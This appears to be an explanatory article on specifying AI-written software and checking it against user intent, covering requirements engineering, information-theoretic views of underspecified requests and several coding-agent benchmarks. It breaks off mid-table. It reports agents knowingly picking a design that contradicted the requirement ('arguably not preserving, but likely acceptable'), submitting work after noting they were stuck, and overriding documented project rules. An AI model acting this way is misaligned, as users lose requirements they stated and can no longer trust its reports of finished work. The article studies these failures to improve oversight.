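# Specifying AI-written software and checking that it does what the user wanted

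## What it means for software to match its user's intent

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step direction. The user types a request in ordinary language, often only a sentence or two, and the agent returns a program. That program can run without errors and still do something other than what the user had in mind. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering decades older than coding agents, is the study of how people say what they want from software and how they check what they get.

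*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model to remove the duplicates from a list of whole numbers. For the list `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the answer is `[1,2,3,4]` if "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each number, and `[1,3,4]` if it means dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both programs are short, run without errors, and look right. A human programmer would settle the question by knowing what the list is for, or by asking. A typical model keeps one copy of each number, a choice that reflects patterns in its training data rather than knowledge of this user.

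Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it because agents produce code faster than people can examine it. The code also compiles, reads well and often passes a few tests, so its mistakes are harder to spot than those in hand-written code.

### Intent, requirements and specifications

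*Intent* is what the user wants the software to do, including wishes the user has not yet put into words. Suppose the numbers in the list are customer numbers, one for each order a shop received in a month, and the shopkeeper wants to write to everyone who ordered exactly once. A *requirement* is a condition the finished software must meet to serve the user's purpose. Here the main requirement is that the program list the one-time customers and nobody else. The shopkeeper's *stated* requirement is "remove duplicates". The *true* requirements are all the conditions the task imposes, whether or not the shopkeeper knows about them, and they probably include some that nobody mentioned, such as how to handle a cancelled order.

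A *specification* describes what a program should do, in prose, examples, assertions or logic. One form is a *postcondition*, a checkable statement that must be true of a function's output whenever the function returns. Lahiri's postcondition for the shopkeeper's reading has two clauses: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is also in the output. This rules out `[1,2,3,4]`, because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it allows `[4,3,1]` and also `[1,1,3,4]`, so a program could satisfy the postcondition and still print the same customer twice.

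A *test oracle* is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right for a given input. It may be a stored answer, a postcondition or a person looking at the screen. An *acceptance test* is a test by which the client or user decides whether to accept the delivered software. For example, the shopkeeper might run the program on last month's orders and see whether the names look familiar.

### Where a correct program can still be wrong

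The shopkeeper's requirement is about people, while the specification is about numbers in a list. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explain how the two connect in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They separate the *machine*, which the developers build, from the *environment*, the part of the world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo course page *Terminology* collects their definitions. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is with or without the machine. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Jackson adds in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that a specification should give the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

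*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes the relation between the three like this:

K, S ⊢ R

K is the domain knowledge, S is the specification, R is the set of requirements, and ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. If the machine meets S and the world is as K describes it, the customer gets R. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* spells out the further condition that K and S must be consistent with each other, since any requirement would follow from a contradiction.

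For the shop, S is that the program returns a number if and only if it occurs exactly once in the list. K is that each order adds one number to the list and that each customer has one number. Together, S and K imply R, which is that the program returns the people who ordered once. If numbers 3 and 4 belong to one person who has opened two accounts, K is false. The program still returns `[1,3,4]`, as S requires, but the shopkeeper sends two letters to someone who should have received none.

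*Verification* checks that a program meets its specification. *Validation* checks that the specification and the program meet the user's intent. The shopkeeper's program passes verification but fails validation. Testing it against S cannot expose the problem, because the error is in K.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the work into four checks. Does the program satisfy the specification? Does the specification, together with the domain knowledge, satisfy the requirements? Did the developers find all the relevant requirements? Did they get the relevant facts about the world right? Easterbrook calls the first two checks verification, because both are matters of logic once everything is written down precisely enough. Lahiri uses "verification" only for comparing code with its specification, and the word has that narrower sense here. In either sense, a computer can in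 principle do the verification. The last two checks are validation, which Easterbrook argues is different in kind because it depends on someone's assessment of the real world, and two people may reasonably disagree about it.

A wrong entry in K can have fatal consequences. Easterbrook retells a case of Jackson's about reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in flight. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense this directly, so the specification makes reverse thrust available if and only if pulses from sensors on the wheels are on. This meets the requirement given two pieces of domain knowledge, that the pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning, and that the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight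 touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, but the false assumption about the wheels was a major one.

Easterbrook doubts that anyone can write down everything a program should do before it is built. Users who see an early prototype usually think of new things they would like it to do, and a delivered system changes the work it was meant to support. A written statement of the problem is therefore always somewhat incomplete, and for many ordinary programs perfecting it would take more work than it saves. This is a fair argument for the way many people now use coding agents, which is to ask for something, look at the result and ask again. Doing so helps users discover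 what they want, but it works only as far as they can see where the result differs from what they want.

Coding agents complicate this further because they may supply premises that nobody gave them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, apply Zave and Jackson's reasoning to such cases. One of their tasks involved a software library that converts raw data into structured records. When some fields of a record failed to convert, a new function was to repair them from fresh data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had converted properly. The agent first considered applying the fresh data only to the failed fields, which would have been correct. It then switched to a design that could also overwrite good fields. In its written reasoning, it called this design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The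 finished code failed two of 69 tests. In the notation above, the agent had added to K the premise that overwriting a field is compatible with "preserving" it, which made the requirement seem to follow.

Asking an agent to review its own work does little about this, because its reasoning still includes the added premise when the review begins. Wang and Zhang tried three established self-correction methods on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The unaided agent solved about 44% of the tasks, and the best of the three methods raised that by two percentage points. In their own method, the agent must report, before it writes any code, each place where it has decided to handle a requirement differently from the text, as if it were advising the people who wrote the task. It must then check every reported choice against the original wording. With this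 method, the agent solved about 50% of the tasks. The gain is modest, given that results varied by two or three points from run to run, though it also appeared with other models. The method also depends on the request covering the point in question. Where it doesn't, the agent can check its premises only with the user.

### From author to supervisor

The user's role has changed within a few years. Lahiri recounts that when OpenAI's Codex model appeared in 2021, AI coding tools were mainly a form of autocomplete. The developer was still the author, and read each suggested line or short block before accepting it. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot coding agent now write, test and debug whole features, while the developer sets tasks and judges the results. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, also finds that developers are moving from writing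 code towards supervising and verifying it.

In *vibe coding*, the person is even less involved. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term for a way of working in which developers describe what they want, accept the code with little or no review, and "forget that the code even exists". They judge the program by running it and keep talking to the model until the program seems to work, as *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) explains. Some authors use the term more loosely. *AfterVibe* (2026) applies it to any change made through a conversation with a coding agent, including changes that other engineers later review. Here, vibe coding means Karpathy's version, in which nobody reads the code.

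AI now writes a large share of new software. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that in April 2026 AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. The Decoder reports that more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production systems comes from its own Claude models. The share is less certain outside the AI companies. A 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains put it at 47% of new code, according to Cross (2026), *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, but nobody has measured the whole industry.

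### Why this is a question of oversight

To oversee an AI system, a person must be able to tell whether it is doing what they want and correct it when it isn't. With software, the first difficulty is finding a standard to judge by. Developers can test code against a specification, but Lahiri points out that they have no independent way to check the specification itself. The user's intent exists only in the user's head, so only the user can judge whether the specification is right.

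Having another AI system check the program helps with verification and can find many plain bugs, but a second model that works from the same request faces the same ambiguity as the first. If it interprets "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy of each", it will write tests that expect `[1,2,3,4]`, and the wrong program will pass them. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) raises this objection to automated validation in general, arguing that a person has to confirm what was meant at some point because the original prompt is ambiguous and the tests and other checks that a model generates are themselves fallible.

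The user has authority over what they want, but not over the facts in K. The shopkeeper may believe that every customer has one account and be wrong, and no pilot or airline could have learned by introspection how wheels behave on a wet runway. An agent with access to the shop's records might find the customer with two accounts before the shopkeeper did, but it could not learn from those records whether the shopkeeper would rather write to that customer once or not at all.

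Users also have little time. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that developers often accept code that looks right without rigorous review, partly because people tend to trust confident output over their own judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) find that review times are longer after firms adopt coding agents. *AfterVibe* observes that reviewers also often lack a short, authoritative statement of what the code should do, so they have to guess at the intent before they can judge the result. Any method for narrowing the intent gap therefore has to use little of people's attention. Lahiri advises getting as many correct specifications as possible out of each question put to the user.

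Software goes through a series of steps from the user's intent to the accepted program, and some of the user's meaning can be lost at each one. The user turns the intent into a request, which leaves out most of the detail. The agent, with or without the user's help, turns the request into a specification, which may be a document, a set of tests or just an unstated interpretation of the prompt. The agent then writes code. Tests, proofs and human readers check the code, and the user or client accepts the software or sends it back. The following sections cover how much a short request leaves undecided, then clarifying questions, written specifications, approved tests, formal specifications, code review and acceptance testing. The last part covers how agent developers use test results and human ratings as benchmark scores and as rewards in training.

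## The bandwidth problem: how much a short request leaves undecided

A request to a coding agent is a message whose purpose is to pick out, from all the programs the agent could write, the ones the user would accept. The words do only part of this. The agent also relies on what it shares with the user, such as the existing code, their earlier conversation and the conventions of ordinary software. Information theory offers a way to express what is still missing:

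missing information = −log₂ P(the agent's reading is acceptable | request, shared context)

P is a probability, the vertical bar means "given", and the result is in bits, with each halving of the probability adding one bit. Suppose half the shopkeepers who type "remove duplicates" want only their one-time customers, and the agent has nothing else to go on. Its chance of reading the request correctly is one in two, so one bit is missing, the most that the answer to one yes-or-no question can supply. If the agent is certain to read the request correctly, no bits are missing, however short the request is. P covers every reading the user would accept, so a shopkeeper who doesn't mind what order the names come in can leave the order out without adding to the missing bits.

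Nobody can work out P for a real request in advance, but the formula helps to show how small uncertainties add up.

### Twenty small choices

Suppose, for illustration, that the shopkeeper's program involves 20 yes-or-no design choices that the request doesn't mention, such as whether a cancelled order counts and whether to include telephone orders. For each choice the agent takes the usual option, which has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so if every choice matters, the program will be unacceptable about 88% of the time.

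Yet the user has little left to tell. The relevant quantity is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to convey which way the choices should go. For one choice with odds of 90% and 10%, it is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

which makes about 9.4 bits for all 20. Without any useful defaults, the total would be 20 bits, and the chance of guessing everything correctly would be about one in a million. The earlier formula gives a smaller figure, 3.0 bits, because it measures only the luckiest case, in which the whole message is "all as you guessed". The 9.4 bits is an average that includes the cases where some guesses are wrong.

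9.4 bits is very little information, since a computer usually stores a single typed character in eight. On average two of the 20 defaults are wrong, and the shopkeeper could correct both in one sentence, but doesn't know which two they are. Somebody has to look through all 20 to find them, and the bit count doesn't include that effort.

If each default is right 99% of the time, the probability that all 20 are right rises to 82% and the entropy falls to 1.6 bits. But in a program with 200 such choices, the probability falls back to 13%. Agents that take on larger jobs therefore need better defaults to stay equally reliable.

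The model makes several assumptions that don't hold in real projects. It treats the choices as independent, which they rarely are. An agent's understanding of why the shopkeeper wants the list affects several details, so the agent will get them right or wrong together. If the errors always coincided, the agent would be right about all 20 choices 90% of the time. The model also treats every error as equally fatal, and it assumes that the agent acts on whatever the user says, which the agent in Wang and Zhang's data-repair task did not do. Finally, it assumes that the user has an answer to each of the 20 questions.

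### What users haven't said, don't know or can't take in

A request can fall short because the user knows something and hasn't said it, because the user doesn't know it yet, or because the agent returns more than the user can absorb. A longer request helps only with what the user already knows.

Users of coding agents seem to leave out a lot that they know. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and makes precise technical corrections. Users who changed their goal partway through accounted for only about 5% to 8% of sessions. This suggests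 that many of the corrections came from people who knew what they wanted and had not spelled it out.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, a language model labelled the objections, and when checked against 100 human labels, it agreed on whether a prompt was an objection 79% of the time. Second, the users were open-source developers who had chosen to install a new logging tool, and a shopkeeper would probably offer fewer precise corrections.

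People who have never thought about a design choice can't state their preference, however patiently they write. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argues that the clients of human programmers usually don't know what questions they must answer, and have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. People also find it hard to imagine how software will behave when it runs. Like Easterbrook, Brooks concludes that clients need to try some versions of a program before they can specify it fully.

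Coding agents may make it harder for users to work out what they want, because users have fewer occasions to think about the design. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) cites earlier research in which users struggled to form concrete intentions when generative AI replaced other design processes. Someone who asks an agent for "a booking page" can receive a finished one without making any of the decisions that sketching it by hand would require, such as where the buttons go.

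Showing users an agent's decisions can make them notice gaps in their request. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes SIDECAR, a tool that presents suggestions and the main agent's decisions. One participant who was building a prototype found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". But another participant, a designer who did not code, saw real gaps in an algorithm her application used and did not consider them relevant to her. Users may have no preference about such a choice and only want a good result.

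Even a user with clear preferences can check only a limited number of decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied agents that use a web browser on someone's behalf. The agents made many of their assumptions at points that nobody could have predicted when planning the task. Participants liked getting clarifying questions during the work, but the researchers expect that asking about every decision, such as whether to trust a particular source, would overburden them.

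An agent could save its user's attention by listing only the decisions that matter, but models are poor at picking these out after the code is written. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a model reviewed the specification, tests and code for ten tasks, three times each, looking for places where the code might differ from what the user intended. Only 4 of the 30 reviews named the point that the specification had left open.

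### What an agent can infer from a partial request

Suppose the checkout of an online shop keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the response was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asks will charge customers twice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* to distinguish between what the user states, what the agent infers and what the task requires.

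The *true requirements* are a set R = {r₁, …, rₙ}, which the project fixes before work begins. Each requirement rᵢ(x) equals 1 if the project in state x meets it and 0 if not. The outcome is the product

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

which equals 1 only when every requirement holds. The *stated requirements*, written R̃, may be incomplete or mistaken. The *inferred requirements*, written R̂, are the agent's working estimate of R. In the payment case, R includes the condition that the shop charge each order exactly once, and R̃ does not.

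The agent can learn of that condition by delivering the retry module and waiting for the owner to notice the double charges and complain. The complaint changes R̃, and then R̂. Or the agent can read the payment logs before delivering the module and change R̂ directly. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it meets all of R while R̃ is still incomplete.

In a random sample of 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, averaging 17 user turns each, human annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. In the sessions with incomplete first instructions, 52% of the substantive requirements that users added later, excluding messages such as "continue", were judged to be ones the agent could have inferred before the user stated them.

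Liu and colleagues describe this 52% as inferable from the project, but the annotators also counted evidence that appeared during the session, including error messages and the results of running the code. An agent could not have had all of this evidence at the start, and the annotators also had hindsight. Even by their count, nearly half of the added requirements were ones the agent could not reasonably have worked out without the user.

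#### How TiGanEval works

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TiGanEval, tests the inferable part. It has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check. The software tasks derive from DeepSWE, the benchmark Wang and Zhang used to test their method.

AI agents converted fully specified tasks into partly specified ones. A planning agent invented a user who understood only part of the task and might be wrong about causes. It gave each missing requirement a "discovery path", a file, record or experiment from which a coding agent could infer the requirement. Other agents built the task, checked that no file revealed the answer and ran trial attempts. Human experts then reviewed every task and repaired the faulty ones.

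Each task has two versions of the opening request. The full version gives the complete specification, with a paragraph for each of the five requirements. The partial version contains only what the invented user would know. It covers none of the requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

In TiGanEval, an agent with the partial request gets up to four submissions. When one fails, a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6-Terra, learns of one practical consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new message. The agent can also ask questions, but the simulated user answers only from what it knows so far, unlike in benchmarks where the user knows every answer and the agent only has to ask.

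Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. The four smallest mostly failed even with the full request, so the comparison covers only the other eight. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model met all five requirements. In the "literal" condition, the agent had the partial request and instructions in its system prompt not to infer anything beyond the user's words. In the other two conditions, it had instructions in its system prompt to treat the user's messages as evidence and to investigate the project.

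| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
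| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

The partial request lowered the models' success rate on the first submission by 53 to 67 percentage points. The all-or-nothing measure magnifies the loss, as in the example of the 20 choices; the average share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points. Assuming that each requirement is met independently fits the results poorly. MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 69% of requirements on average under the partial request. If each had been independently 69% likely, it would have met all five in 16% of tasks, but it did so in 28%. Some tasks are easier than others, and an agent that understands one requirement often understands related ones.

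#### Prompting, feedback and planning

Telling the agent to treat the request as evidence raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points over the literal condition. A better prompt would probably help an ordinary agent less, because the literal prompt even told the agent to leave alone any unmet requirements it noticed.

Feedback from the simulated user also helped, but after four submissions every model still did worse than on its first attempt with the full request. When the user reported a problem, the eight models met the underlying requirement by the next submission in 37% to 59% of cases. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user reported a problem with them.

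The model could usually write the required code. Liu and colleagues found that, when given the full request, it met 84% of the reported requirements it had failed to meet in either of the two submissions after the report. A complaint describes the consequence of breaking a rule without stating the rule itself. In one task, the user reported that the program sometimes finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The rule was that the program must release the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent could fix and test the reported case but miss the others.

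The researchers also tried a plan mode, in which the agent had to investigate and write a plan before it could edit anything. None of the three models they tested succeeded more often this way. GPT-5.6-Luna met slightly more requirements, and Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met fewer. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

An audit of 100 failed attempts found the same weakness in 72 of them, where the main problem was how the agent handled evidence in the project. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own. In 21, the agent reran a recorded case but never fixed the violation that the output showed. In 10, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

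In one task, an invented user called Marek asked two models for a nightly check on whether a company's services still had their intended settings. His request ran to several paragraphs and described past incidents well, but it stated only one of the five requirements. GPT-5.6-Luna met that one on its first try. Marek then complained that one continuing problem had produced several records. To fix this, Luna adopted the project's own rules for keeping records, which also satisfied a requirement Marek never mentioned. After two more complaints, it had met all five. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements on its first try but never met a third, and it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

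The loss of 53 to 67 points is not an estimate for everyday requests, because TiGanEval's partial requests cover fewer than one of the five requirements on average, and its makers chose requirements that a short request would miss. But the benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because the project always contains the answer. It also leaves out Anthropic's models, one of which helped build the tasks.

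Giving the models only the partial request generally hurt their results more on research tasks than on software tasks. On software tasks, the eight models met 56% to 81% as many requirements with the partial request as with the full one. On research tasks, the range was 30% to 66%. An agent usually discovers a missed software requirement when something fails to run properly. Leaving out a research requirement, such as the right control for an experiment, often causes no visible failure, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading.

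### Is precision unavoidable?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) that no agent, however capable, can spare people the work of being precise. He was answering supporters of programming in English or Dutch, who assumed that the formal language made programming hard and that a cleverer machine could take over part of the work. Dijkstra replied that the total work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is work too, and a worse interface can mean more work on both sides. Formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. Dijkstra thought that the naturalness of our native languages amounts to the ease with which we can use them to make statements whose nonsense isn't obvious.

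Brooks similarly concluded that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. The essence is working out the concepts, such as what data there are, how they relate and what should happen to them. The accident is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a machine. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, removing all of it speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain is possible only if *a* is at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was.

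*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, applies the argument to coding agents. Its example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents, published with a specification that users could give to an agent to build their own version. The specification includes database fields, formulas for the delay before a retry, and whole algorithms in pseudocode, which Gonzalez regards as code in another form. Even so, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the programming language Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a simple test job, creating an empty repository.

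All three are right that something has to settle every detail, because a running program does one definite thing with each input. But the user doesn't have to write every detail down, because P in the formula at the start of this section depends on the shared context as well as on the request. A person who asks for a list in alphabetical order doesn't have to explain the alphabet. A specification needs to be as detailed as the code only if its reader shares no context with the writer.

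Brooks allowed for such cases. Programs that generate sorting routines worked well in 1986 because a few parameters described each problem, and experts had already worked out which method suited which parameters. Brooks thought ordinary software was seldom like this. Language models have widened the exception, since the code they are trained on includes many versions of a login page or a booking form.

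Sometimes people also adjust to the default. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to buy standard payroll programs because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s they were buying them, although neither the programs nor the companies' needs had changed much. Brooks argues that computers had become so cheap that a custom program was no longer worth its price, so companies changed their payroll procedures to fit the software. A default can be acceptable because the user is willing to live with it, but customers won't get used to the double charge.

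The length of specifications does little to settle the dispute. Symphony's specification is very detailed, but it is one-sixth as long as the program OpenAI published with it, so it still leaves much to the programmer. *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes an opposite case, in which the creator of a software library published 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests, with no code, and Claude implemented the library in 250 lines of Python. Gonzalez's failed build is a single attempt in a less common language. Some experienced programmers have changed their minds. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) is by a software engineer of several decades who largely accepted the argument that a precise specification is code until about late 2025.

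TiGanEval is a better test, and its results count against the strong form of both positions. With the full request, the eight models met every requirement in 80% to 98% of the software tasks on their first attempt. The request was in ordinary English, with one paragraph per requirement, and the project supplied the rest, so users did not have to write anything like code. But when the requests left out most of those paragraphs, success fell sharply, even though the project contained the missing information. Shared context helps only as far as the agent reads it and draws the right conclusion. Dijkstra's warning about nonsense that isn't obvious also fits the payment case, where "add a retry module" sounds sensible.

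*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) measured which unstated requirements models meet by default. The study used 60 plausible requirements for three applications (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), with prompts that stated some requirements and left out others. In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 71% for requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary, and 23% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The difference between general conventions and special cases is likely to last longer, because a special case depends on facts about one user or project that no convention covers.

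Defaults also change without notice, so a user who relies on one may lose it when the model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

Stating every requirement also causes problems. As the number of requirements in the prompt rose from one to 19, accuracy on them fell by as much as 19%, with the largest drops in weaker models. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* likewise puts the lowest total cost between no specification and a complete one. Users therefore have to choose what to mention, and they do not choose very well. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from developers' published prompts, models met 65% without being told.

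## Clarifying questions before the code is written

When a request leaves out details, an agent can ask about them. The agent, rather than the user, then has to decide which details to bring up. ClarifyGPT, a 2024 system, looked for ambiguous requirements and asked the user about them before generating code. Today's coding agents can also ask questions but seldom do, as the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Code showed.

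### When a question is worth asking

The agent starts by looking for points that the request and the project leave open. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a data-cleaning program. A user reports that importing tab-separated files strips the spaces around each value even when the option to strip them is off. The report doesn't mention comma-separated files, and the right fix doesn't change how they are imported. The benchmark's 163 tasks average 4.5 such unstated points each. The agents had nobody to ask, and missing an unstated requirement was the main cause of failure in 24.5% to 46% of runs.

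Next, the agent estimates which answers would change what it builds, because a question is useless if every answer leads to the same result. If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, an assistant could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

The agent then asks the most valuable question, updates its interpretation of the request and reassesses the remaining questions, since one answer can settle several of them or raise new ones. It stops when no remaining question is worth the user's time.

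The breakfast example comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, who write the value of a question *a* as

V(a) = E[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, o is the user's answer, y is a result the agent could produce, and U(y) is how useful that result is to the user. E is a probability-weighted average, and the outer one is taken over the possible answers. The first term is how well the agent can expect to do, on average, after hearing the answer. The last term is the best it can expect to do with what it knows now. The rule is to ask when V(a) is greater than the burden the question places on the user.

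Suppose the agent's default is wrong with probability p, a wrong default means L minutes of rework for the user, and the user's answer is certain to be right. Then V is p × L. With a 20% chance of a mistake that takes 60 minutes to fix, asking saves 12 minutes of rework on average. If the user needs two minutes to read and answer the question, the agent should ask. With a 2% chance of the same mistake, asking saves an average of 1.2 minutes of rework but still takes two, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even probability is 2/60, or about 3.3%.

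The two minutes may be an underestimate. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. If the user has turned to another job and needs 12 minutes to get back into it, the question takes 14 minutes and saves only 12, so it is no longer worth asking. Five such questions in one message would still be worthwhile, because together they take 22 minutes and save 60.

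The user may also not know the answer. If a question takes two minutes and an answer would save 12, the agent should not ask it when the user has less than a one in six chance of knowing.

An agent that judges questions one at a time can also ask too many. In the earlier example of 20 choices, each default had a 10% chance of being wrong. If each mistake wasted an hour, all 20 questions would pass the test, and the shopkeeper would spend 40 minutes answering them. An agent that first asked what the list was for might not need to ask most of the others.

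The calculation is easy, but the agent has to estimate both p and L. If it is 99% sure of a default that is wrong, it will have no reason to ask about it.

### Whether agents notice what they don't know

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when they need help. It used 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, with three to five gaps added to each. Of the gaps, 42% were missing facts, such as the number of seconds that makes a pit stop "quick", 36% were phrases with several reasonable meanings, and 22% were contradictions. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague gave the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

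The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it had all the information and then when some was missing and it could ask questions.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, able to ask | Software, full information | Software, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
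| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

As in TiGanEval, all-or-nothing scoring makes the drop larger. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but no model found more than 37% of those in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fall back on common patterns, even when the task needs something else. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

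The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, so having someone to ask hardly changed their behaviour. Claude often did detect it, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

To score the asking itself, Trinh and colleagues combine *recall*, the share of gaps the agent asks about, with *precision*, the share of its questions that concern a gap:

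Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. Such a low score discourages agents from asking about everything. But the score counts every gap equally, which suits a benchmark where missing any gap makes the program fail. In ordinary work, a question about who can see customers' addresses matters more than one about the colour of a button.

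The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask clarifying questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than a one in four chance of finding a gap. Training improved precision and recall on new tasks, and the model solved more of them. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, so what it learned was at least partly general.

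### How much questions recover

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of clarifying questions when an agent builds a whole program for a client. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the original conversations between client and freelancer, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

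The agent receives an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, for as many rounds as it likes. The client has the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks. When the agent decides to stop asking, the researchers freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants. The benchmark has 512 of these questions in total. The runs are separate because a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would alert the agent to a requirement it had missed.

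GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models. It passed 67% of the tasks and scored 87.5% on the questions about the client's wishes. GLM-5.3 Flash came last on delivery, at 39%. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured delivery without any questions and with the complete requirements supplied at the start:

| Model | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
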